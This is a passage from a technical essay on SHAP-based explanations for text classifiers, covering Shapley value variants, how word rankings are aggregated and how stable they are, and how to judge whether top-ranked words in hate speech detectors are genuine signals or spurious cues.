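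Chen and colleagues argue that both approaches have uses, because interventional values are "true to the model" and conditional values are "true to the data". To support the interventional approach, they use a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them, one after another, to the average. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was nearly guaranteed, because the interventional value of a feature in a logistic regression is exactly the change in log-odds from setting that feature to its average. The experiment therefore illustrates what interventional values measure but is not independent evidence for them.

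The test of the conditional approach used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a lasso, which tends to drop correlated features. Conditional values shared the credit among correlated genes and so found more of the 40. This suits a biologist who wants to know about the disease rather than the model. But much of the advantage came from compensating for the genes the lasso dropped. A model that spread its weights more evenly shared the credit among correlated genes without conditional values.

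Interventional values are the better fit for checking whether a detector relies on a group's name, because that is a question about the model. Conditional values could still help when a developer has removed the group names from a detector. If the detector now relies on "mosque", a conditional explanation can give credit to "Muslim" and so reveal the indirect dependence. Chen and colleagues suggest this use for sensitive features in general. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes an unresolved dispute about whether a feature with no direct effect, like "Muslim" here, should count as an input at all. Interventional values also have a drawback, which is that they depend on the classifier's response to word combinations that no one would write.

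### Linear SHAP and ELI5 compared

For a linear classifier, the interventional Shapley value has a very simple form:

φᵢ = *w*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − E[*x*ᵢ])

Here *w*ᵢ is the word's weight, *x*ᵢ is its value in the text, and E[*x*ᵢ] is its average value in the background texts. Linear SHAP uses this formula. Once it has the averages, it needs one subtraction and one multiplication per word, without running the classifier. SHAP also has an option for linear models that accounts for correlations between words, but it doesn't support the sparse format that software normally uses for bags of words, where most entries are zero.

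ELI5's contribution is *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, with nothing subtracted. Suppose a word has a weight of 2, and *x*ᵢ is 1 if the text contains it and 0 if not. If 30% of the background texts contain the word, its SHAP value is 2 × (1 − 0.3) = 1.4 when it is present and 2 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.6 when it is absent. The last column uses a background in which 90% of the texts contain it.

| | ELI5 | SHAP, word in 30% of background | SHAP, word in 90% of background |
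|---|---|---|---|
| Word present | 2 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Word absent | 0 | −0.6 | −1.8 |

The values for present and absent differ by 2 in every column because all three columns describe the same weight. ELI5 measures a word's contribution relative to a text without the word, while SHAP measures it relative to an average text. If the background consists mostly of posts about Muslims, the word "Muslim" will therefore get a small SHAP value in any post that contains it, however large its weight. The two tools nearly agree on words that are rare in the background. If the word appeared in 2% of the texts, SHAP would give 1.96 when it is present and −0.04 when it is absent.

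SHAP moves the amounts it subtracts into the base value, which becomes the average score of the background texts. Lundberg and Lee's paper gives the base value as *b*, the score of an empty text, but the values would then add up to the prediction only if the subtracted amounts happened to cancel out. The documentation for SHAP's linear explainer correctly uses the average score.

SHAP can attribute part of a prediction to words that are absent from the text. SHAP's *Sentiment Analysis with Logistic Regression* explains a TF-IDF classifier that labelled 85% of 5,000 film reviews correctly. The developers note that absent words, such as "bad" in a favourable review, are often just as important as those present. A similar explanation of a harmless post could attribute much of its low score to insults it does not contain, which ELI5 would never list.

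This is consistent with missingness, which concerns features whose value is unknown or hidden. In a bag-of-words model, every word in the vocabulary is a feature with a known value, even if that value is zero. A transformer's features are the tokens of the text, so an explanation of BERT contains no absent words. The "SHAP value of a word" can therefore mean different things for the two kinds of classifier.

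### Exact enumeration and Kernel SHAP

Other classifiers have no such shortcut. An exact calculation needs the classifier's output for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of a text's *n* words. A 20-word text has 1,048,576 subsets. At 1,000 texts per second, explaining it would take about 17 minutes, and explaining a 30-word text would take more than 12 days. Averaging over 100 background texts would multiply these times by 100. Exact enumeration assumes nothing about the classifier, but it is practical only for very short texts.

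*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares 24 ways of estimating Shapley values, and treats how to remove a feature and how to avoid checking every subset as separate questions. The most obvious way to save time is to pick some word orders at random, add the words one by one in each order, and average how much each word changes the classifier's output. For a text of *n* words, each order requires *n* + 1 outputs.

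Kernel SHAP uses the outputs more efficiently. It scores a selection of subsets and then fits the simple model *g* to the scores by weighted linear regression, much as LIME does. The difference is in the weights. For a subset with |*S*| of the *n* words, Lundberg and Lee derived the weight

π(*S*) = (*n* − 1) / [ C(*n*, |*S*|) × |*S*| × (*n* − |*S*|) ]

where C(*n*, |*S*|) is the number of subsets of that size. With these weights, a regression on all the subsets gives exactly the Shapley values. For the empty and the full text the formula divides by zero, which amounts to an infinite weight, so *g* must match both of them perfectly.

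For the invented detector, the perfect match fixes the base value at 0.05 and the sum of the two word values at 0.90. Values of 0.50 for "hate" and 0.10 for "women" would fit the two one-word texts exactly, but they add up to only 0.60. Because the two texts have equal weights, the regression splits the 0.30 shortfall evenly, adding 0.15 to each value. The results are 0.65 and 0.25, the same as before.

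In a six-word text, Kernel SHAP gives a subset of one or five words a weight of 0.167 and a subset of three words a weight of 0.028, so nearly empty and nearly complete texts influence its explanation most. TextExplainer's weights fall steadily as words are removed, so a nearly empty text counts for less than a half-empty one. This is one reason the two methods can give different explanations for the same classifier.

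*SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) reports that implementations of Kernel SHAP usually score 2*n* + 2,048 subsets. For 20 words that is 2,088 subsets, about 0.2% of all possible subsets. Lundberg and Lee tested the method on two decision trees, one using ten features and the other using three out of a hundred. Kernel SHAP needed fewer model outputs than sampling random orders to reach a similar accuracy. These are small models of tabular data, so the result does not establish how many subsets a transformer needs.

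In the shapiq demonstration, Kernel SHAP used 50 evaluations to explain the sentence "I really loved this amazing film", whose six words have only 64 subsets. It gave "amazing" 0.156, "loved" 0.147 and "really" 0.137, with the other three words between −0.02 and +0.05. The six values add up to 0.472, the difference between the scores of the full sentence and a fully masked one. The matching total doesn't show that the individual values are accurate, because the regression forces them to add up to it even when the estimates are poor.

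Kernel SHAP works with any classifier that returns a score, including a commercial service. Its standard version replaces removed words with values from background texts and averages the resulting scores, which assumes that features are independent. If a mask token replaces the removed words instead, there is no averaging over background texts, and the SHAP values depend on the choice of token.

### Tree SHAP and Deep SHAP

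Tree SHAP is a fast method for decision trees and combinations of trees. To find the output for a subset of words, it follows the usual branch at each question about a word in the subset. At a question about any other word, it takes both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by its share of the training texts. In the example with "Muslims" and "vermin", the output for a post that contains both words is 0.25 when neither is in the subset, 0.5 when only one is, and 1 when both are.

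The obvious way to do this would still go through every subset, so its running time would double with every extra word. Tree SHAP tracks all the subsets together as it moves down the tree, so its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) compares Tree SHAP's values with those of the decision-path method, which ELI5 uses. Both methods' values add up to the difference between the average prediction and the prediction for the text, but only Tree SHAP averages over every order in which the words can be added. Tree SHAP's values are exact under its own definition of an absent word. That definition estimates the conditional average from the training texts in each branch, and the estimate can be inaccurate when a split on a related word has already been skipped. A newer variant uses background texts to compute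 interventional values, and its computation time grows with the number of those texts.

For neural networks, Lundberg and Lee proposed Deep SHAP. It computes SHAP values for small components of the network and passes them backwards from the output to the input. This is much faster than running the network thousands of times, but it needs access to the network's internals. It also assumes that the features are independent and each component is roughly linear, so its values are approximations.

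### The partition method for text

For a transformer, SHAP normally uses the partition method. It arranges the tokens in a tree, joining neighbours into small groups and small groups into larger ones until a single group covers the whole text. The calculation then starts at the top:

1. SHAP masks the whole text, then the left half, then the right half, and compares the outputs with that for the full text.
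2. It divides the total between the halves as if they were two words. Each half gets the average of what it adds on its own and what it adds to the other half.
3. It splits each half into its two parts and divides that half's credit between them, taking into account what they add with the other half masked and with it present.
4. It continues down the tree until it reaches single tokens or runs out of evaluations.

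If the calculation reaches every token, it produces Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for teams with subgroups. Owen values average only over orders in which the members of each group are added consecutively. According to SHAP's documentation, the number of evaluations needed for an exact calculation with a balanced tree grows with the square of the number of tokens. For 20 tokens, it is on the order of 400 instead of 1,048,576.

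Using a tree reduces computation, but the values then depend on which tree is used. Suppose a hypothetical detector adds 0.9 to its score for "Muslims are vermin" only when all three words are present. Ordinary Shapley values give each word 0.30. If the tree first joins "are" and "vermin", then "Muslims" forms one side of the top split and gets 0.45, and the other two words get 0.225 each. If the tree first joins "Muslims" and "are", then "vermin" gets 0.45 and "Muslims" gets only 0.225. The choice of tree can therefore double the credit given to "Muslims", even though the detector and the text are the same. For a linear model, the tree makes no difference.

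Because of this grouping, a set of closely related features receives the credit it would get as a single feature, regardless of how the classifier behaves when the explainer separates them. The documentation presents this as an advantage. It is useful for a word that the tokenizer has split into pieces, since the pieces rarely mean anything on their own. It is less useful when the tree puts an insult and its target in different branches, because it has then separated words whose meaning depends on their combination.

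When evaluations run out early, whole chunks of text keep a joint value. In the film-review tutorial, "cheap cardboard sets" and the comma after it share −0.022, and the nine tokens of "am willing to put up with a lot." share 0.016. The chunks also change with the scale. In probabilities, "to good" has its own joint value, but in log-odds it is part of "it is to good". SHAP's *Partition explainer* defends joint values for text by arguing that it makes sense to credit a contiguous passage. But someone investigating a particular group's name most needs to know how much the name itself contributed, and a joint value can't show that if the chunk also contains an insult.

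The method is still slow. In the tutorial, it took two and a half minutes to explain 20 reviews, each cut to 500 characters. At that rate, 1,000 texts would take more than two hours.

Researchers can also reduce the computation by choosing larger units from the start. Kaeberlein and Alikhani (2025), in *Reversing Causal Assumptions*, did this with a classifier that estimated an American football team's chance of winning from its fans' online comments. They used a grammatical parser to group words into short phrases and gave each phrase a single SHAP value. "Game" on its own had pointed slightly towards losing, with a value of −0.006. The phrase "bad game" got −0.022, which suggests that the word's negative value had come from phrases like this one. But phrases recur less often than words, and when Kaeberlein and Alikhani kept only units that occurred at least 100 times, none of the ten strongest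 was a phrase.

Zhao and colleagues instead use the phrases that the classifier detects. Their model, a convolutional neural network, has 150 filters that scan a product review for patterns of one, two or three words. Each filter passes on only its strongest match. Kernel SHAP then divides the prediction among the 150 filters, however long the review is, and each filter's value goes to the phrase it matched. Since a filter can only match words in the review, absent words get no credit. The approach requires access to the model's internals and works only for networks of this type, so it cannot explain predictions from BERT or a commercial moderation service.

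## From single explanations to a ranking of words

Developers can build a global word ranking in two ways. With a linear classifier, they can sort the vocabulary by weight, as ELI5's show_weights does. With any classifier, they can explain many texts and combine each word's attributions into one score.

Training fixes the weights, so a ranking by weight stays the same whatever texts the detector reads afterwards. A ranking built from local explanations also depends on how often each word occurs in the explained texts and which words it appears next to, so it can change when the developer explains different texts.

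### Combining the attributions

Let φᵢ(*d*) be the attribution of word *i* in text *d*, or zero if the text does not contain the word. If there are *N* texts and *n*ᵢ of them contain the word, four common scores are

mean absolute value = (1/*N*) Σ |φᵢ(*d*)|

signed mean = (1/*N*) Σ φᵢ(*d*)

mean where present = (1/*n*ᵢ) Σ φᵢ(*d*)

maximum = max |φᵢ(*d*)|

The method of combining scores across texts can decide which word ranks first. Suppose a developer explains 1,000 texts. A slur occurs in 10 of them and gets +0.6 each time. "Muslim" occurs in 200 and always gets +0.05. "Black" occurs in 100, with +0.3 in half of them and −0.3 in the other half.

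| | Slur | "Muslim" | "black" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | 0.006 | 0.010 | **0.030** |
| Signed mean | 0.006 | **0.010** | 0 |
| Mean where present | **0.600** | 0.050 | 0 |
| Maximum | **0.600** | 0.050 | 0.300 |

All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things. The mean absolute value measures how much a word moves the scores across the whole collection, in either direction. The mean where present is the word's average effect in the texts that contain it. Multiplying that effect by the share of texts that contain the word gives the signed mean, so "Muslim" gets 0.05 × 20% = 0.010. "Muslim" ranks first by signed mean because people mention Muslims often, although the slur moves the score twelve times as much when it appears.

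SHAP's *bar plot* documents the library's standard chart, which uses the mean absolute value and shows at most ten bars unless the user asks for more. For text, SHAP's tutorials also use signed averages. *Emotion classification multiclass example* averages the attributions for "joy" over three short texts and advises readers to use more data. In these texts, whether "feel" or "hopeful" ranks higher depends on whether the average includes texts where the word is absent. "Feel" gets +0.178 and +0.109 in two of the texts, and "hopeful" gets +0.250 in the third. "Feel" ranks higher when averaged over all three texts (0.096 versus 0.083), but "hopeful" ranks higher when each word is averaged only over the texts that contain it (0.250 versus 0.144).

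Frequent words also benefit from noise in the attributions. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) points out that even "the" can collect enough small random scores to reach a high total. Dividing each word's total by its number of occurrences can instead put a word that occurs only once at the top.

Their solution uses anchors. A word is an anchor in a text if the classifier very probably keeps its prediction when software replaces other words at random but leaves that one in place. Among texts with the same predicted label, they score a word as

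score = (1/α) × *a* − (1/α − 1) × *b*

where *a* is the word's share of all anchors, *b* is its share of all the other words, and α is the assumed probability that an anchor is real rather than noise. Suppose α is 0.5. If "the" makes up 2% of the anchors and 5% of the other words, it scores 0.04 − 0.05 = −0.01. A slur that makes up only 1% of the anchors but never occurs elsewhere scores +0.02. A simple count of anchors would have put "the" first.

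Mor and colleagues tested such lists by deleting the top words from every text and measuring how far the probability of the predicted label fell. On a spam detector for reviews of toys and games, deleting the words on their list lowered the probability more than deleting those ranked highest by plain sum or plain average. This is good evidence that the classifier used the listed words, but it doesn't show whether those words have anything to do with spam.

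### Which texts to explain

Suppose the developer of the invented detector now explains 1,000 posts that all contain the word "Muslim". If "Muslim" still gets +0.05 each time, its mean absolute value rises from 0.010 to 0.050. It moves ahead of "black" if the figures for "black" stay the same. Someone who saw only the new chart might think the detector had become more sensitive to "Muslim".

The right sample depends on what the ranking is for. A random sample of a platform's posts can show how the detector behaves in everyday use. The lists by Hartmann and colleagues cover only misclassified texts, so they can help explain the services' errors but not show which words influence the services' decisions in general.

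Computing time also leads people to use small samples. The published anchor software took almost two days to process 10,000 documents when Mor and colleagues ran it. They cut this to a little over an hour by improving the code, then used shortcuts that made the calculation up to 30 times faster with a slight loss of quality. The bar charts in SHAP's film-review tutorial cover 20 shortened reviews. That is enough to demonstrate the software, but most words in them will occur only once or twice.

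A developer can also divide the texts into groups and rank the words separately in each. The user can supply the groups, or SHAP can use a decision tree to find groups of texts with similar SHAP values. For a harmful-content detector, an obvious division is between hateful and harmless texts. If "black" gets +0.3 in insults and −0.3 in posts about clothes, the two lists will show the difference.

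There is some evidence that separate lists also describe individual predictions better. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) tested detectors of machine-written text, comparing a single global list with separate lists for each dialogue act (the function of an utterance, such as asking a question). Deleting words that were on the separate lists changed the predictions more than deleting words that were on the global list, and the difference was statistically significant in every setting tested.

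### What a ranking hides

In the invented example, "black" has a signed mean of zero, the same as a word the detector ignores. It ranks first by mean absolute value, but that measure does not show the direction of its effect. A real word's effect can also change direction. In SHAP's film-review tutorial, "but" raises the probability of "positive" by 0.055 in one review and lowers it by 0.114 in another.

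Reporting two scores for each word helps. *Explaining the Deep Natural Language Processing by Mining Textual Interpretable Features* (Ventura, Greco and colleagues, 2021) adds up only a word's positive influences on each label to get its absolute influence. It then subtracts the word's total for the other labels to get its relative influence, with zero as the minimum. The paper uses its own measure of influence, but the same calculation works with the invented figures. "Black" has an absolute influence of 15 on both "hateful" and "not hateful", so its relative influence is 0. "Muslim" has an absolute and a relative influence of 10, and the slur has 6 for both. A high absolute influence with a low relative influence suggests that a word's effect depends on context.

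Neither score can show which context matters. Ventura and colleagues describe a toxicity classifier that assigned a probability of 0.17 to a sentence calling a certain politician "an awesome man" and 0.89 to one calling the same politician "an intellectual". A ranking might list both the politician's name and "intellectual", but the reader would still not know whether the classifier reacts to "intellectual" in general or only next to that name.

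Words can also rank lower because software splits them into pieces. The last "sci-fi" in one of the film reviews gets +0.112 in total, but this is split across three pieces, the largest of which gets +0.059. Synonyms also split the credit, much as the parts of the Rutgers address did in ELI5's weight table. Adding up the attributions for "Muslim", "Muslims" and "Islam" within each text before averaging gives a single score for the topic.

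Ventura and colleagues merge the inflected forms of a word automatically. This usually makes a list easier to read, but it can hide differences between the forms. In the emotion example, "feel" pushes towards "joy" in two texts, while "feeling" gets −0.203 in the third, where it comes before "so hopeless". Merging them would give a signed mean of only 0.028.

SHAP can find features that carry much the same information by training a small model on every pair of features. This is practical for a table with a dozen columns. The newsgroup classifier has 35,800 words, which would require about 641 million models, so a developer would have to limit the method to a shortlist of, say, 20 words, which has 190 pairs.

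Absent words are a further complication. For a linear bag-of-words classifier, SHAP gives them values as well, and this has an odd effect on the averages. Suppose the developer uses the same texts as the background and as the texts to explain. If a share *p* of them contains a word with weight *w*, and the model records only whether the word is present, its mean absolute SHAP value is

2*p*(1 − *p*)|*w*|

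Exactly half of this score comes from texts that do not contain the word. The signed values for presence and absence cancel out, so their mean is zero for every word and is useless for ranking. The formula also shows why ranking by weight and ranking by SHAP can give different orders for the same model. A word with a weight of 2 that appears in 1% of texts scores 0.04, while a word with a weight of 0.5 that appears in 20% of texts scores 0.16.

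A ranking for a transformer can't include absent words, even when their absence is important. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Are we still able to recognize pearls?*, built a detector of AI-written peer reviews. A language model first scored each review on eight markers, one of which was the absence of personal signals such as "I think". According to SHAP, this marker and repetitive patterns were the strongest predictors. SHAP could rank the absence of personal signals only because the developers had made it a feature.

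Finally, a low score does not prove that a word has no effect on a classifier's output. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives an example with two features, where all the data points lie on a ring. The first feature affects the function's output, but its SHAP value is zero at every data point. This is possible because interventional SHAP also runs the model on combinations of values that never occur in the data, and the outputs for those combinations can cancel the effect.

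Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing and averaging the SHAP values. They prove that a small average then does justify dropping the feature. A developer could do this with a bag of words, although the shuffled "texts" would be random mixtures of words. A transformer has no fixed column for each word, so the method can't be applied to it directly. The ring is an artificial example and doesn't show that real detectors often use a group's name in a way the ranking misses, but an auditor still can't clear a detector of bias just because "Muslim" is missing from its top 20 words.

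### Whether the order is stable

Authors rarely explain why they show 10 or 20 features. *CLE-SH* (Kim, Lee and Seo, 2024) examined 33 biomedical papers from a single week that used SHAP with machine learning. Of those that showed only some of the features, 15% used a selection method to decide how many, and most of the rest simply picked a number such as 10, 15 or 20. The review is small and covers only biomedical papers, but the bar chart's default of ten features encourages the same habit in other fields.

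One reason the order can change is that estimation methods such as Kernel SHAP and LIME use random samples, so running them again on the same text can give different attributions. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.944 between repeated runs of LIME on unchanged data, where 1 would mean an identical order. The orders agree closely overall, but neighbouring features can still swap places.

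*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) tested how stable SHAP rankings are under such randomness. The experiments explained 30 predictions from each dataset 50 times, using neural networks trained on tables with 12 to 30 features. On data about German loan applicants, a test at the 5% level could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the predictions. The most stable explanation had six confirmed ranks. A post with 100 tokens has many more pairs of tokens with close scores, so there is little reason to expect its ranking to be more stable with a similar amount of computation.

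The other reason is the sample of texts, which matters even when the SHAP values are exact. Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, drew 1,000 samples of 50 observations each from data on bicycle rentals. They found one order of the features in 69.4% of the samples and another, with the month and the working-day indicator swapped, in 29.1%. A chart based on a single sample would have shown only one order.

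Neuhof and Benjamini therefore give each feature a range of possible ranks:

1. Compare every pair of features with a paired test, using their values in each explained observation.
2. Tighten the threshold for significance to allow for the number of tests.
3. Count how many features are significantly above a given feature and how many are significantly below it. These counts set the best and worst rank it could have.

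If no text contains more than one of the three invented words, "black" clearly ranks first by mean absolute value. Comparing "Muslim" (0.010) with the slur (0.006) gives a one-sided *p*-value of about 0.024, which a standard correction for the six one-sided tests raises to about 0.10. These two words therefore share ranks two and three, and a "top two" with a 95% guarantee would have to include all three words.

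The correction becomes severe with a large vocabulary. Goldwasser and Hooker avoid it by testing the top feature against all the others, then the second against those below it, and stopping at the first failure. On the invented figures, their method would just confirm "Muslim" in second place. They also estimate how many samples are needed to separate two features:

*n* = (*z* / gap)² × (σ₁² + σ₂²)

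Here *z* is 1.96 for a 5% error rate, the gap is the difference between the two scores, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the individual values. Separating "Muslim" from the slur takes about 950 texts. With the same variances and a gap of 0.001, it would take about 15,200. Words near the bottom of a top 20 often have nearly equal scores, so their exact order is rarely worth reporting.

Both calculations assume that the averages are roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful for a slur that occurs in 10 texts out of 1,000. If another sample included it 17 times, its score would rise to 0.0102, above that of "Muslim". Neuhof and Benjamini offer a version based on resampling that relies less on this assumption, but no method can recover much information from ten occurrences. A developer can leave out words below a minimum frequency if a separate search covers rare slurs.

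Kim and colleagues propose a simpler way to choose the length of a list. Their software tests each feature against the next one down and cuts the list at a significant gap, by default between 10 and 20 features. This is better than always stopping at 20, but the default range is still arbitrary, and a clear gap after rank 14 does not make the order of the first 14 reliable. SHAP's own result format has optional fields for standard errors and confidence bounds. These describe the uncertainty of individual values, so the user still has to work out how uncertain the ranks are.

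### Choosing between a single explanation and a ranking

A local explanation has the opposite weakness to a ranking, since it cannot show whether a pattern recurs across texts. In the invented example, the word "black" pushes one text strongly towards "hateful" and another equally strongly away from it. Each explanation may be accurate for its own text, but a developer who reads only one will not see that the word has the opposite effect in the other.

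*Explainable Authorship Identification in Cultural Heritage Applications* (Setzu, Corbara and colleagues, 2023) describes how the two kinds of explanation can work together. One example is a classifier that guesses whether the author of an English text is a native Spanish speaker. It gives a high weight to "especial", a common misspelling of "special" among Spanish speakers. The ranking shows this general rule, and a local explanation shows whether the rule affected a particular decision.

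A moderator deciding on one post needs the local explanation, which can point to an insult in a long message or suggest that the score came mainly from a group's name. The global ranking helps little because its top words may not occur in the post, as with the kidney-stone message. If the same name keeps appearing in explanations of harmless posts, the moderator has a reason to report the pattern to the developer, who can check how common it is.

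A developer can quickly find words that should not matter, such as usernames, by ranking words by weight or by their mean SHAP value in the texts that contain them. Mean absolute SHAP values over a random sample of posts then help decide which of these words to fix first, since those that almost never occur are less urgent. Before changing anything, the developer should read local explanations of texts that contain the word, including some in which its value was negative.

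An outside auditor usually has no access to the weights, so they have to build the ranking from local explanations. This ranking can support a statement such as "on this sample of harmless posts, 'Muslim' had one of the ten largest average effects", as long as the auditor also reports the sample, the formula and the uncertainty in the ranks. A single explanation can serve as an example, but the auditor has to count cases across many texts to estimate how often the problem occurs.

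## When a top-ranked word is signal and when it is a spurious cue

A ranking of the words with the largest effects on a hate speech detector is not enough to show that the detector is biased or that it works. Yet many readers will conclude that it is biased if "Muslim" is among the top ten words, and they will probably conclude that it works if "scum" is there instead.

### Three claims in one ranking

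A ranking makes it easy to merge three claims:

1. The word goes with the label in the data.
2. The detector relies on the word.
3. Relying on the word is right for the task.

We can check whether a word is associated with a label by counting how often it appears in the labelled posts under each label. To tell whether the detector relies on the word, we have to test the detector itself, for example with an explanation or an edited text. Whether the detector should rely on the word depends on how the label is defined, which we can't determine from the posts or the detector.

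A detector can ignore a word that is associated with the label. The invented detector, for example, looked only for "vermin" and ignored "Muslims", although the two words often occurred together. An association is also weak evidence that the label depends on the word. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows this with a toy example of reviews. If people who write about pizza are mostly satisfied and people who write about sushi mostly aren't, "pizza" is associated with positive reviews. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a review doesn't make it less favourable.

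The reverse is possible too. Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of these four reviews:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| The pizza was great | positive |
| The pizza wasn't great | negative |
| The pizza was disappointing | negative |
| The pizza wasn't disappointing | positive |

"Great" appears in as many positive reviews as negative ones, so it has no association with the label. Yet replacing it with "disappointing" reverses the label every time. A logistic regression trained on these word counts, with the usual penalty on large weights, would give every word a weight of zero.

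Eisenstein was responding to a 2021 paper in which Gardner and colleagues count every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, because context can always change what a word contributes. On that view, "amazing" is as spurious as "pizza" in "the pizza was amazing". Eisenstein replies that almost every word will correlate with the label unless the data are perfectly balanced, so someone has to use knowledge of the task to pick out the correlations that matter. In the hate speech dataset HateXplain, nearly all posts with ordinary words for Muslims are labeled hateful. The same could easily be true of posts with a slur, and no one could tell from the counts alone which of the two belongs in a definition of hate.

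### From "top-ranked" to "spurious"

The argument that a high-ranking word is a spurious cue needs three premises:

1. The attributions are faithful, so the word really does change the detector's output. If the explainer has misdescribed the detector, the rest of the argument has nothing to stand on.
2. The word ranks high because of its effect in the relevant texts. This fails if the word is merely frequent, or if the auditor explained only posts that mention it.
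3. The definition of the label gives the word no role, or a smaller one than the detector gives it.

The last premise clearly holds for "mathew" and atheism but is doubtful for "kill" and hate speech. The definition of hate speech gives a group's name a role, so the auditor has to find out whether the detector uses the name beyond that role. A large attribution to the name in a hateful post can't settle this, because a good detector would also produce one.

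### From "sensible-looking" to "trustworthy"

A list of insults and threats at the top of a ranking is reassuring, but it takes even more premises to get from there to a trustworthy detector:

1. The attributions are faithful. Plausibility is poor evidence of this, as TextExplainer showed when it explained a character-based classifier in terms of sensible whole words.
2. The list leaves out nothing important. A cue can be missing because its credit is spread over several words, like the Rutgers address, or because it is rare.
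3. The detector combines the listed words correctly with their context.
4. It will do the same with texts unlike those in the sample.

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) provides evidence that detectors can fail on context. It contains 3,728 short English test sentences, divided into 29 tests. Eighteen tests cover different kinds of hate, and the other eleven contain harmless sentences that closely resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" next to "I hate immigrants". Ten trained annotators checked the labels, five per sentence, and the final set includes only sentences where at least four agreed with the intended label.

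When Röttger and colleagues ran Perspective on HateCheck in December 2020, it flagged every direct threat, but also 96% of harmless sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die" and 84% of those that quoted hate in order to condemn it. They did not compute attributions, but an explanation of these errors could easily have highlighted "die" or the quoted insult. Both are reasonable cues for hate speech, but the model didn't account for the words around them.

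A good result on HateCheck has a similar limitation. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only that a particular weakness is absent. Another commercial service, SiftNinja, made no errors on neutral and positive sentences about protected groups but caught only 9% of the hateful sentences.

### Words that are needed but not enough

HateCheck defines hate speech as abuse targeted at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it. By this definition, "I hate women" is hate speech, but "I hate oranges" and "I love women" are not. A detector should therefore take the word "women" into account in "I hate women", but it should not flag a text just for containing that word.

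Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, give a general account of such words. They use two probabilities from the theory of causation. In words, these are

probability of necessity = P(the label changes if the word is replaced | the text has the word and the label)

probability of sufficiency = P(the label appears if the word is added | the text has neither the word nor the label)

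In film reviews, the probability of necessity and the probability of sufficiency are both close to zero for "Titanic", since a different title would leave the reviewer's opinion unchanged. "Not" often has a high probability of necessity, because removing it can reverse the meaning, but a low probability of sufficiency, because adding it to a random review won't necessarily make the review negative. "The movie is brilliant" has a high probability of sufficiency for a positive review.

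Joshi and colleagues call both "Titanic" and "not" spurious because they define spuriousness as one minus the probability of sufficiency. They concede that this is strict, as context can modify almost any word. In *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) show how strict it is. They call part of a text sufficient if every text that contains it gets the same label, and prove that sufficient explanations exist only if no complete text is contained in another with a different label. "Great" and "not great" break this condition. So do two sentences from HateCheck, the hateful "Muslims are scum" and a harmless one that contains it and calls such statements deeply hurtful. Since even the whole hateful sentence is insufficient, low sufficiency can't be what makes a single word a spurious cue.

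A better test is whether a word's role in the detector's prediction matches its role in determining the correct label. "Titanic" should be neither necessary nor sufficient for a prediction, so any reliance on it is a fault. "Not" should often be necessary, and a detector that ignored it would be worse. A group's name is like "not" in that it can be a genuine signal, but it can still cause errors when a detector treats it as sufficient.

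The two kinds of word also need different tests. A developer can replace "Titanic" with another title and check that the prediction stays the same. To test whether "women" is enough by itself to produce the prediction, the developer has to keep "women" and change the rest of the sentence. Replacing "women" with "oranges" in "I hate women" should change the prediction whether or not the word is enough by itself.

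When a classifier is tested on a new sentence to see whether it relies on a particular word, the result also depends on what else the sentence contains. Joshi and colleagues show this with models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, which tend to predict that it does whenever the two share most of their words. A fine-tuned BERT was correct on 12.9% of one set of high-overlap pairs where one sentence did not follow from the other, and on 82.5% of another such set. The harder set also required the model to handle constructions that were rare in training, such as certain passives, so its score did not measure reliance on shared words alone. Similarly, a detector may flag a harmless sentence about women because of an unusual phrase rather than the word "women".

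Removing a needed word can also reduce accuracy. When Joshi and colleagues erased information about shared words from a model's internal representation, its accuracy on the hardest examples fell sharply. Erasing a pair of exclamation marks that they had planted as an irrelevant cue had little effect. Kennedy and colleagues similarly saw accuracy fall when they deleted group names.

### Detectors that SHAP cannot tell apart

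A SHAP value merges the two properties into one number. The new invented detector in this table has the same SHAP values as the earlier one, 0.65 for "hate" and 0.25 for "women":

| Text | Earlier detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "women" | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| "hate" | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| "hate women" | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In the new detector, "women" adds 0.50 to the score of the empty text and nothing to the score of "hate". These contributions average 0.25, the same as the earlier 0.10 and 0.40. But with a threshold of 0.5, only the new detector flags "women" by itself.

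The example isn't a rare coincidence. If the empty text scores 0.05 and the full text 0.95, then

φ(women) = 0.45 + ½ × [*v*(women) − *v*(hate)]

where *v* is the score of each word alone. The SHAP value depends only on the difference between the two one-word scores. Every detector that scores "hate" 0.40 higher than "women" gives the same explanation, and "women" alone could score anything from 0 to 0.60.

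Whether a word is necessary or sufficient for a flag also depends on the threshold. At 0.5, "women" is not necessary in either detector, since both flag "hate" alone. If the developer raises the threshold to 0.6, the earlier detector flags only the full phrase, so "women" becomes necessary but not sufficient, as the definition of hate speech requires. The new detector stops flagging "women" alone, but it still flags "hate" whatever its target. The SHAP explanation stays the same because it explains the score, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

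*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) refers to a general version of this result, in which each term of the Shapley sum measures how sufficient a feature is relative to a particular subset of the other features. SHAP loses this information when it adds the terms into a single value.

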